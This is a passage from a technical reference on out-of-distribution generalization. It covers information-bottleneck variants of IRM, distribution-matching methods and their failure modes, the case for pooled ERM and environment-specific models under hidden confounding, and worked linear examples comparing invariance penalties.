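Ahuja and colleagues turn this idea into two methods. IB-ERM chooses the predictor with the lowest output entropy among those whose average training risk is below a threshold. IB-IRM does the same, but considers only predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint.

Their theory covers linear models whose inputs are an invertible mixture of invariant and spurious features. The support of the invariant features overlaps if every value they take in a new environment also occurs in some training environment, even if its frequency differs. The table shows when each method is guaranteed to reach the lowest possible worst-case risk.

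| Task | Invariant features | Invariant support overlaps | Spurious support overlaps | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full or partial | No | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
| Classification | Full | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
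| Classification | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression | Full | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partial | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The top row is an impossibility result for any algorithm that applies when a gap separates the two classes in training. Suppose the invariant features lie near (1, 0) for label 1 and near (−1, 0) for label 0. A vertical boundary through the origin and a diagonal one both separate the classes perfectly, but they can disagree about a new point at (−1, 2), and no training data can determine which is right. Linear regression avoids this problem because the training labels determine the slope, which then applies to any value of the features, whereas a class label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on.

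When both kinds of support overlap and the invariant features are fully informative, ERM succeeds even if it uses spurious features. But the overlap has to include combinations of features. If every digit from 5 to 9 were red in training and every digit from 0 to 4 were green, a classifier could use colour alone, make no training errors and fail on a green 7, even though every shape and both colours had appeared in training.

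The bottleneck matters in the two rows where only the invariant support overlaps, as when a familiar animal appears against an unfamiliar background. If the invariant features are only partially informative, IB-ERM fails there and the IRM constraint is needed too. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two spurious features, one a noisy copy of the invariant feature and the other a noisy copy of the label. The IRM constraint excludes the copy of the label, and the bottleneck excludes the copy of the invariant feature. They recommend IB-IRM when the case is unknown, because it has a guarantee wherever any of the four methods does.

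### Why compression removes a noisy copy

The guarantee for IB-ERM requires the spurious features to be surplus in a specific way. In the training environments they must satisfy

Z_spu = A Z_inv + W,

where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of the invariant features Z_inv and of the label noise. A predictor with weights a on the invariant features and b on the spurious ones then has the output

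a·Z_inv + b·Z_spu = (a + bA)·Z_inv + b·W.

Suppose this predictor has the lowest possible training error. It must then predict the more likely class for every value of W, including values that push the output towards the other class. Deleting b·W therefore changes none of its training predictions. But it lowers the entropy, because the sum of two independent, bounded variables has more entropy than either one alone, as long as both vary. So the solution with the lowest entropy must have b = 0.

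For example, let Z_inv be 1 or −1, let W be 0.5 or −0.5, and let A = 1, with all combinations equally likely. The predictor Z_inv + Z_spu equals 2Z_inv + W, which takes four values and has 2 bits of entropy. Removing W leaves the compressed predictor 2Z_inv, which takes two values and has 1 bit. If Z_spu falls to −3 in a new environment while Z_inv is 1, the original predictor outputs −2 and the compressed one still outputs 2.

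The proof sets the risk threshold at exactly the irreducible noise, which is unknown in practice. Entropy is also hard to optimize, so Ahuja and colleagues minimize

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (IRMv1 penalty) + γ × Var(Φ)],

with λ = 0 for IB-ERM. The variance limits the entropy because a normal distribution has the most entropy of any continuous distribution with a given variance. However, dividing a feature by 10 cuts its variance by a factor of 100 without removing any information, and a later layer can reverse the scaling. The theory prevents this by bounding the size of the weights.

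The penalty can also speed up training. In the two-bit example, gradient descent without a penalty eventually drives the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight to zero, but very slowly. When colour matches shape 90% of the time and γ = 0.58, the ratio is still at least 0.09 under ERM by the time it has fallen to 0.001 under IB-ERM.

### Results on linear tasks and images

Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on a linear version of the cow and camel problem, where the animal determines the label. The background matched the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the three training environments, and its values were 100 times as large as the animal's. Test error was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM, and 0% for both IB-ERM and IB-IRM. With six environments, IB-ERM's error was 2% but IB-IRM's was 43%, so IB-IRM was not reliable in practice despite having the broadest guarantee. In a regression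 task with partially informative features, the squared errors were 13.4 for ERM, 13.0 for IB-ERM, 11.2 for IRM and 11.7 for IB-IRM.

These are the test accuracies on images, in percent:

| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, one colour per digit | Full | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | Partial | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
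| Terra Incognita (animals at a new camera location) | Full | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (objects on coloured backgrounds) | Full | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

IB-ERM gained nine points on COCO, which is the closest test of the theory because the test backgrounds have colours that never occur in training. The gain on Terra Incognita is less certain because it comes from three runs with one test location. For both datasets, Ahuja and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the annotators did not need the background to label the images.

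The new version of Colored MNIST has ten classes, each with its own colour. In one training environment, every image has the colour that matches its digit. In the other, 10% of images have a random colour. Every combination of digit and colour should therefore occur in training, and according to the table of guarantees, ERM should succeed given enough data. The 11-point gain from the bottleneck probably reflects faster learning from the few examples of rare combinations. Even with the bottleneck, the model falls well short of the 99.0% reached by a model trained on images with randomly assigned colours.

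On the original version, IB-ERM scored 50.2% and ERM scored 16.8%, but guessing would also give 50%, so the penalty may have just suppressed the model's predictions. Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings for these results on test data. When they chose them on training environments instead, all four methods scored below 20%.

### When the spurious feature is the simpler one

Adding a noisy copy of the invariant features always increases entropy, but replacing those features with a simpler spurious one can reduce it. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which shape consists of two bits and the label, before noise, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With the label noise and colour rates of the original Colored MNIST, the two shape bits have an entropy of 2 bits and predict 75% of the labels, while colour has an entropy of 1 bit and predicts 85% on average. The bottleneck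 penalty therefore favours colour, which is also more accurate. Only the IRM constraint discourages using colour, because the relation between colour and label varies across environments.

A strong bottleneck can select the shortcut even when the invariant features are fully informative. Suppose the label is whether a digit is 5 to 9, so shape determines it, and colour matches the label 95% of the time. A representation that distinguishes ten equally common digits has 3.3 bits of entropy, while colour has 1 bit. If training minimizes the error rate plus γ times the number of bits, the colour representation scores better once γ exceeds about 0.022. A network that first reduced the shape to the one-bit label would avoid this problem. Entropy measures how much a representation varies, not how hard it is to compute, so the penalty's effect depends on how far the network has processed the shape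 by the layer where the penalty applies.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure the difficulty of the computation as well. They model a learner as choosing the predictor p that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the predictor and then the labels:

L(p) + N × (average bits per label given p),

where L(p) is the length of the predictor's description and N is the number of training examples. Suppose a colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and a shape rule 2,000, and that shape predicts the label perfectly while colour is right 90% of the time. Colour then leaves 0.47 bits per label to describe, so the shape rule gives the shorter total only above about 4,200 examples. If colour were right 80% of the time, the switch would come at about 2,700.

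Compression can also help if the spurious feature is the more complex one. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to Colored MNIST, drawn from a different bank of random patterns in each environment. Memorizing the patterns would let a model predict the training labels better than shape allows, but it takes many bits. The theory therefore predicts that models will use shape at moderate dataset sizes and switch to watermarks only when there is enough data for better prediction to outweigh the extra complexity. To test this, the researchers trained networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one accuracy depended on. Across the settings for colour and watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

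Ordinary training therefore already seems to favour simple features. An additional bottleneck would help most against spurious details that take many examples to memorize, but could be harmful when the spurious feature is a single bit of colour.

Newer methods try to control what the bottleneck keeps. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) warns that a tight bottleneck keeps dominant features and discards subtle but informative ones, and it tries to recover the subtle ones layer by layer. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) starts from the inequality

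I(S; X_inv) + I(S; X_sp) ≤ C,

where S is the model's representation, C is its capacity, and X_inv and X_sp are the invariant and spurious parts of an image. Information about style then takes up capacity that the model could use for content. But the inequality does not determine which of the two a smaller C would remove. The method therefore avoids guidance derived from images, which would carry their style into training, and anchors the bottleneck to text.

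### Removing information about the environment

Another group of penalties removes only the information that identifies the environment, by making the features follow the same distribution everywhere. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network is trained to predict an example's environment from its features, and the feature extractor is trained to make that prediction fail. CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare summary statistics of the features across environments, and MMD uses the averages of many functions of the features. All three assume that the features worth keeping are equally common in every environment, so they would penalize a model for using contact at clinics A and B.

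Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that matching feature distributions forces errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose 10% of patients have flu at one clinic and 50% at another, and a blood test identifies flu perfectly at both. If the features have the same distribution at both clinics, any classifier that uses them must predict flu for the same share r of patients at each. Its error is at least |r − 10%| at the first clinic and |r − 50%| at the second, so the two errors total at least 40 percentage points. A model that is perfect at the first clinic must therefore be wrong for at least 40% of patients at the second. Matching rules out using the blood test because positive results are more common at the second clinic.

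The general theorem, for environments S and T, is

error in S + error in T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²,

whenever d_Y is at least d_Z. Here d_Y and d_Z are the distances between the two environments' distributions of labels and of features, each measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. For the two clinics with perfectly matched features, the theorem gives only about 7 percentage points, so it can be quite loose.

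Zhao and colleagues study domain adaptation, in which the model has labels from S but only unlabelled inputs from T, so the forced errors can go unnoticed. In their experiments on three collections of digits with different label frequencies, DANN's accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while its accuracy on the labelled collection kept rising. In domain generalization, all the training environments have labels, so the conflict at least shows up as higher training error.

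Matching can fail even when label frequencies are equal across environments. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, inputs run from −1 to 0 in one environment and from 1 to 2 in the other. The label is 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 otherwise, so a single rule is perfect in both. Adding 1 to the inputs of the first environment and subtracting 1 from those of the second matches the two distributions exactly. But the matching itself creates concept shift, because the same feature value now has opposite labels in the two environments. Any classifier that uses only the matched feature therefore has error rates that add up to 100% across the two environments.

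### Matching within each class

An obvious repair is to match the distribution of the features separately for each label. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* describes a version of DANN that does this with a separate environment classifier for each class. The blood test now passes, because among patients with flu it is always positive and among the others it is always negative. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove that with features matched in this way,

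error in S + error in T ≤ 2 × (highest error rate for any class in S).

Coughing passes the same test in the earlier label-shift example, which has the same two flu rates. Predicting flu for anyone who coughs gives an error rate of 20% in each class, so the errors at the two clinics add up to 40%, the most they can. But matching within classes does not make the label rule stable. At the first clinic, always predicting no flu would halve the error to 10%.

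Matching within classes also fails if the invariant features vary within a class. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, construct an example with inputs x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where the label is 1 if the hidden feature c is at least 0, and α depends on the environment. Within each class, c is spread evenly over these ranges:

| Environment | α | c, label 1 | c, label 0 | x₁, label 1 | x₁, label 0 |
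|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments, and thresholding x₁ at 1.5 gives 100% training accuracy. In the test environment, this rule correctly classifies only a quarter of the examples with label 1, and its accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and would classify every example correctly, but it fails the matching test because c has different ranges in the two training environments.

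Mahajan and colleagues found that networks can still rely on a simple spurious feature even when the stable feature has a similar distribution in both training environments. In their artificial dataset, the simple feature predicts the label reliably in one training environment, with slight noise in the other, and not at all in the test environment. The stable feature has a more complicated relation to the label. Test accuracy was 58% for ERM, 53% to 63% for methods that match features overall, and 56% to 65% for those that match within classes. They suggest that the networks learned the simple feature first and kept it because shifting its distribution within each class was enough to satisfy the penalty.

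Accuracy rose to 78% when the penalty instead applied to differences between the representations of examples with the same value of the stable feature. This penalty requires knowing the stable feature, or having several images of the same object, such as photographs of one person from different angles. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) argues more generally that the right technique for making predictions invariant to a spurious factor depends on the true causal structure, so training data may not be enough to choose between matching overall and matching within classes.

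## The case for pooled training and environment-specific models

Every penalty described so far gives up some training accuracy to make the predictor more consistent across environments. This may be pointless if the label rule is stable for the full input, because ERM can learn the rule from the pooled data. If the rule changes because an important variable is missing from the data, there may be no useful invariant predictor.

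### When pooled data are enough

Under pure covariate shift, ERM with unlimited data and a flexible model already satisfies IRM's constraint. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result for finite data in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable. Maximum likelihood is the same as ERM with cross-entropy, or with squared error when the noise is normally distributed.

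Their theorem assumes n training examples from one distribution and a test distribution with the same P(Y|X). It also assumes that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its d parameters gives the true P(Y|X). The excess risk is the test risk minus the test risk of those true parameters. With probability at least 1 − 2δ and enough data,

excess risk ≤ c × Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n,

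where c is a constant. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises around the true parameters. The inverse of I_S shows how uncertain each combination of parameters remains after training, and I_T shows how much an error in that combination costs in the new environment.

Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every algorithm that uses the same data. Any small region of possible true parameters contains one for which the algorithm's expected excess risk is at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). Maximum likelihood therefore has the best possible worst-case rate, up to constants and the logarithm. The result also applies to several training environments if we treat the pooled data as the training distribution.

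In the linear regression example, the d inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in training. In the new environment, the mean moves by a distance a and the variance becomes s², so the trace is a² + s²d. With ten inputs and no shift, the trace is 10. If the mean moves by 10 and the variance stays at 1, the trace is 110, so ERM needs about eleven times as much data for the same accuracy, and no penalty can remove that need in general.

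A method that relies on an extra assumption can still do better on problems where the assumption holds. Ge and colleagues' lower bound applies to the worst case over a region of parameters, so an algorithm that assumes some coefficients are zero could beat the bound when those coefficients are zero. This may be why the bottleneck penalty, which favours models that ignore colour, helped on the version of Colored MNIST in which shape determines the label.

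The theorem also needs training inputs that vary in every direction. If colour matched shape in every training image, I_S would have no inverse and the bound would be infinite. The theorem can require a lot of data, since the threshold in the linear example grows like d³ when the shift is large. It guarantees nothing for a network with more parameters than examples. This limits Ge and colleagues' argument that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, because expressive models have many parameters.

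### When the model cannot express the rule

Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 and Y = X², but the model can only fit a straight line. In training, 45% of inputs are 0, 45% are 1 and 10% are 2. In the new environment, the shares of 0 and 2 swap, while P(Y|X) stays the same. Even with unlimited training data, the line that ERM finds has a squared error of 0.49 in the new environment, while the best line for that environment has an error of 0.19.

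The usual remedy is to multiply each training example's loss by

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x),

which here gives weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5 and leads to the best line. Ge and colleagues prove that ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters when the model is misspecified, and that the weighted version still works if the weights are bounded. They also construct a case in which weighting is the best possible method. When the model is well specified, weighting has no such benefit and its error bound is never smaller than that of ordinary maximum likelihood.

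Domain generalization cannot use these weights, because no inputs from the new environment are available. This leaves a possible role for cross-environment penalties. In the COSTLY and CHEAP example, V-REx lowered the worst-case risk of a model that could not give different predictions for different inputs. A supporter of pooled training would reply that a better model solves the problem more directly. In the example above, adding an X² term makes ERM correct in both environments.

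### How many environments it takes to find the invariant features

Pooled training has a weaker case when some features are stable and others are not, since ERM will use both. But a penalty may be unable to tell them apart. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyse a model with a label of 1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features:

Z_inv = Yμ + noise with variance σ²
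Z_spu = Yμ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The frequency of each label, μ, and σ² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² can differ. The model's inputs contain enough information, in principle, to recover all the hidden features.

If the inputs are a linear mixture and the representation is linear, whether IRM's constraint rules out spurious features depends on whether there are more training environments than spurious features. If there are, then except in degenerate cases, every representation that satisfies the constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If there are not, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

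Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 1 and two spurious features with means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other, all noise variances are 1, and the labels are equally common. The sum of the two spurious features then has a mean of 3 for label 1 and −3 for label −1 in both environments. Predicting the label from the sign of this sum gives an error rate of 1.7% in each, compared with 15.9% for the invariant feature alone and about 1% for all three features together. The sum's relationship to the label and its risk are the same in both training environments, so the IRM and V-REx objectives are lower for the sum than for the invariant feature at any λ. In a new environment where the spurious features have means (−2, −1), the sum predicts the wrong label 98.3% of the time.

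A third training environment with means of (3, 1) would reveal the problem, because the sum would have a mean of 4 there. No combination of the two spurious features would have the same non-zero mean in all three environments. Colored MNIST has two training environments and, loosely speaking, one spurious feature, which may be part of why IRM and V-REx succeed on it. A dataset of photographs can have far more spurious features than environments.

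For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. When an input's spurious features are close to those typical of a training environment, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, it uses all the features, as ERM does. With 1,000 spurious features, one version of this predictor differs from the invariant one on at most one training example in 37 trillion, so the IRM and V-REx penalties barely distinguish the two. But in a new environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

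The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. There is no obvious reason why a network would learn a rule that changes just outside the training data. In a talk on *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the researchers suggest that limiting the complexity of the representation might help. They also think that, under stronger assumptions, the required number of environments might grow only with the square root or logarithm of the number of spurious features.

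### Choosing causal features by hand

Researchers can use expert knowledge to select invariant features instead of searching for them. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, work, education, benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on three sets of features: those that almost certainly influence the label, a larger set of "arguably causal" features, and all available features. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is arguably causal, since it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anticausal, because diabetes makes it more likely.

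They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and chose settings using data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in the training domains and in the new one, up to sampling error. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with only causal features. Five tasks had anticausal features. Models that used only these features did extremely badly in the new domain in two of those tasks, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy there in all five.

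The comparison with the smallest feature set is not very informative about stability. That set contained only 5 of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal model did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal set is a better test. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy with this set was statistically indistinguishable from the drop with all features, so the extra features improved accuracy without clearly making it less stable.

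Eight of the tasks had enough training domains for methods such as IRM, V-REx, IB-IRM and the AND-mask. Nastl and Hardt found that none of these methods improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.

They suggest a possible explanation, which is that if every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if the weights also depend on the label. In the original Colored MNIST, for example, each environment contains every combination of shape, colour and label, so the environments are positive reweightings of one another, but the best classifier in training is mostly wrong in the test environment.

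### A hidden confounder that changes between environments

The theory behind causal features assumes that the data include every direct cause of the label, but surveys and hospital records rarely do. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that missing causes explain both why ERM is hard to beat and why non-causal features help. The paper focuses on a hidden confounder whose distribution differs between environments.

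To see the effect of such a change, return to damp housing as a hidden cause of both coughs and flu. Suppose that 60% of people in damp homes and 20% of others cough. Suppose also that 40% of people in damp homes and 10% of others have flu, whether or not they cough. Two towns differ only in how many people live in damp homes:

| | Town with 20% damp homes | Town with 60% damp homes |
|---|---|---|
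| People who cough | 28% | 44% |
| People with flu | 16% | 28% |
| Flu among people who cough | 23% | 35% |
| Flu among people who don't cough | 13% | 23% |

A change in P(U) alone has changed P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X). No single model that uses only coughs as input can be right in both towns, and ignoring coughs does not help, because the overall flu rate differs too. If the data also included housing, the label rule would be the same in both towns and only covariate shift would remain.

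Reddy and colleagues show that confounding can even reverse the sign of a relationship. In their simulations,

X = 0.3U + noise
Y = X − 2U + noise,

and the mean of U depends on the environment. In their illustration, Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. They report that IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly.

A simplified version explains why. Suppose U is 2 for everyone in one training environment and −2 for everyone in the other, and the noise in X has variance 1. The slope is 1 within each environment, but the environment with larger X values has much smaller Y values, so the pooled slope is −0.76. The pooled line passes through zero and has the same risk in both environments, so the V-REx penalty is zero. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because multiplying the line's predictions by a constant would not lower the risk in either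 environment. Both methods therefore return ERM's solution for any λ. X fails the exact IRM condition, because the mean label at any given X differs by 8 between the environments. A constant prediction also fails, because the average label is −3.4 in one environment and 3.4 in the other.

### Environment summaries, proxies and experts

In this example, the inputs contain a clue about U if we look at a whole environment at once. The mean of X in an environment, m, is 0.3U, so

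Y = X − 6.67m + noise.

A regression on X and m recovers the correct slope of 1. In a new environment where U is 4, the mean of X is 1.2 and the rule correctly predicts X − 8, although neither value occurred in training. The pooled line has a squared error of about 38 there, on top of the noise in Y. Reddy and colleagues give their models similar summaries of X, including its mean, standard deviation and quantiles. The models can then make different predictions for the same input in different environments, which an invariant predictor based only on X cannot do.

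They found that proxies helped more. A proxy is a variable that carries information about U, such as a humidity reading when U is damp housing. In the simulations, adding up to 20 proxies steadily reduced both the squared error and the concept shift, and so did making a single proxy less noisy. This may also be why non-causal features helped in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Unless a proxy reveals U completely, some concept shift usually remains, because what a given reading indicates about U still depends on how common each value of U is. A strict invariance penalty might therefore exclude a proxy that would have reduced the error.

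Another option is to train a separate expert for each value of the confounder. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) starts from the identity

P(Y | X) = Σ_u P(u | X) P(Y | X, u).

The experts P(Y | X, u) stay the same across environments, while the weights P(u | X) change. In the housing example, the expert for damp homes predicts a 40% chance of flu, and the expert for dry homes predicts 10%. If 52% of people cough in a new town, about 80% of its homes must be damp, and the combined prediction for someone who coughs is a 38% chance of flu. Reddy and colleagues note that this method needs discrete proxies and cannot handle confounder values absent from training.

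They also give a general argument for environment-specific models. If t is the environment, Φ the features and Ŷ the prediction, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | t) + I(Y; t) − I(Y; t | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within environments. The next two are label shift and concept shift, and the last is the information the prediction loses from the features. Reddy and colleagues argue that label shift and concept shift cancel when U influences both X and Y, so a model should maximize the first term and minimize the last. In general, the two shifts don't cancel exactly. For the two towns, with coughing as the feature, label shift is 0.015 bits and concept shift is 0.011 bits.

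### Measurements on tabular data

Reddy and colleagues estimated the size of each shift in eight tabular datasets. Their published values for concept shift are about 2 bits for seven of the datasets, which is impossible because a binary label carries at most 1 bit. The chain rule gives concept shift from their other estimates, as label shift plus the shift in P(X|Y) minus covariate shift. The table uses these corrected values, in bits:

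| Dataset | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift (from the chain rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Public health coverage | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Student answers (ASSISTments) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

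All the shifts occur together in every dataset, as we would expect if a confounder changed. But other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, if states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, the label mechanism itself differs between them. Reddy and colleagues asked a language model to suggest possible confounders, but its suggestions cannot show that those confounders caused the shifts.

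They also compared tuned models on five of the datasets. Average accuracy in the new environment was 80.9% for an ordinary neural network, 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM. IRM's low average may reflect problems in training more than confounding. On the diabetes data, its accuracy averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 32 points across random seeds. On three other datasets, its accuracy did not vary across seeds, which suggests that the network had learned to make the same prediction for every input.

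Boosting combines many simple models, usually small decision trees, and often does well on tabular data. Reddy, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that boosting copes well with hidden confounding because it implicitly identifies suitable environments.

### What the defenders of invariance can reply

Invariant predictors are designed for the worst-case shift, which the tabular tasks may not include. In the regression example that motivated IRM, the pooled rule beats the rule based on the cause X₁ until the noise variance in the effect X₂ rises from 1 to about 11. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features do best only under a strong shift. They accept the theory but question whether its assumptions hold in typical tabular data, and they say it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed.

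Some supporters agree that such datasets are needed. Salaudeen and Koyejo, in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), propose a method that uses conditional independence to separate causal from anticausal mechanisms. On real datasets, its average accuracy was only competitive with other methods, but its accuracy in the worst domain was the highest. They call for more real-world benchmarks that show worst-case behaviour.

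Environment-specific models also need information that domain generalization does not provide. Estimating the mean of X in a new environment requires a batch of its inputs, so the method cannot make a prediction for the first patient at a new clinic. Without such data, we have to assume that something stays the same between training and test domains, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Hidden confounding does not necessarily rule out such an assumption. For instance, *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026) develops a strong notion of invariance for prediction in confounded models.

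Even with a batch of inputs, an environment summary relies on its own invariance assumption, that P(X) changes only because U does. In the simplified regression example, suppose something else raises X by 1 in the environment where U is 2. The correct rule is still X − 4, but the summary rule predicts X − 10.67 because it attributes the higher mean to a rise in U. Its squared error is 44 plus the noise in Y, compared with 4.5 plus the noise for the pooled line with the wrong slope. The number of environments is also a limit here, because two training environments provide only two values of m, too few to show whether its relation to the label is linear. The prediction for a third environment assumes that it is.

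## One linear model under four kinds of shift

Each penalty has so far appeared mostly in examples that suit it or embarrass it, which makes the penalties hard to compare. Changing one part of a single model at a time separates them more clearly. The calculations below are this reference's own worked example, except where they name a paper. The model is

X₁ = an input with variance v
Y = bX₁ + N, where the noise N has variance s
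X₂ = cY + M, where the noise M has variance 1

All variables have mean zero, and X₁, N and M are independent. The loss is squared error, data are unlimited, and (w₁, w₂) stands for the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. There are two training environments with equal weight. In the first, b, c, v and s are all 1. The second differs in one respect:

- **Case A:** the variance v of X₁ is 4.
- **Case B:** the noise variance s is 4.
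- **Case C:** the effect c of Y on X₂ is 2.
- **Case D:** the effect b of X₁ on Y is 2.

In the first three cases, the label's mean given its cause is always X₁, so the causal predictor is (1, 0). In case D, the label mechanism changes, so no single predictor is causal in both environments.

### The penalties at the causal predictor

The causal predictor's error is N, which makes the penalties easy to compute.

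- The risk is the variance of N, which is s.
- The mean gradient is −2E[N X₁] = 0 for the X₁ weight and −2E[N X₂] = −2cs for the X₂ weight.
- The IRMv1 derivative is the sum of each weight times its mean gradient, 1 × 0 + 0 × (−2cs) = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, a zero value of this sum in every environment is equivalent to their invariance condition. The gradient of an unused weight therefore never counts.
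- The gradient of one example for the X₁ weight is −2N X₁, which has variance 4sv.

These are the values in the two environments:

| At weights (1, 0) | A: X₁ more spread out | B: noisier label | C: stronger effect on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| IRMv1 derivative | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean gradient, X₁ weight | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean gradient, X₂ weight | −2 and −2 | −2 and −8 | −2 and −4 |
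| Gradient variance, X₁ weight | 4 and 16 | 4 and 16 | 4 and 4 |

Only IRMv1 has a zero penalty in all three cases. V-REx has a positive penalty when the label noise changes. Matching mean gradients over both weights gives a positive penalty in cases B and C. Fishr, which matches gradient variances, gives the same penalty for a harmless change in the inputs as for a change in noise.

A positive penalty affects the model only if some change in the weights would reduce the penalty. Suppose the model has no access to X₂. In case B, the gap between the two risks is 3 for every w₁, so V-REx does not affect the weight. If X₁ is normally distributed, Fishr's gap in case B is also constant, and in case A it is smallest at the correct weight of 1.

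A little weight on X₂, the effect, reduces the errors, especially where the noise or the inputs vary most. In case B this narrows the gap that V-REx, mean-gradient matching and Fishr each penalise, so all three move the model towards X₂. Fishr does the same in case A. In case C, matching mean gradients increases both weights. Ramé and colleagues usually apply Fishr only in the last layer, but that layer's penalty also trains the features below it, so a network could still reintroduce X₂ into its features.

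### The predictors that each method selects

A zero penalty at (1, 0) is not enough to keep a model there either. The mean gradient for the X₂ weight is negative in every column of the table, so giving X₂ a small positive weight always lowers the average risk. The next table shows which predictor each method selects as the penalty weight grows without limit, with ties for the smallest penalty broken by the lowest average risk.

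| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.29, 0.71) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| IRMv1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), tied with (−0.5, 0.5) |
| V-REx | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Equal mean gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Equal gradient variances, X₁ weight | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.52, 0.43) |

The last row assumes normal distributions, and the row for mean gradients omits the extra step in Koyama and Yamaguchi's method. The entries for V-REx follow from the risk when b = 1,

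(1 − w₁ − cw₂)² v + (1 − cw₂)² s + w₂².

The formula is linear in the variances v and s, so a predictor with equal risks at two values of either variance has the same risk at every value of that variance. But c is squared in the formula, so a predictor can have equal risks at two values of c and a different risk at a third.

### Case A: every method keeps the effect

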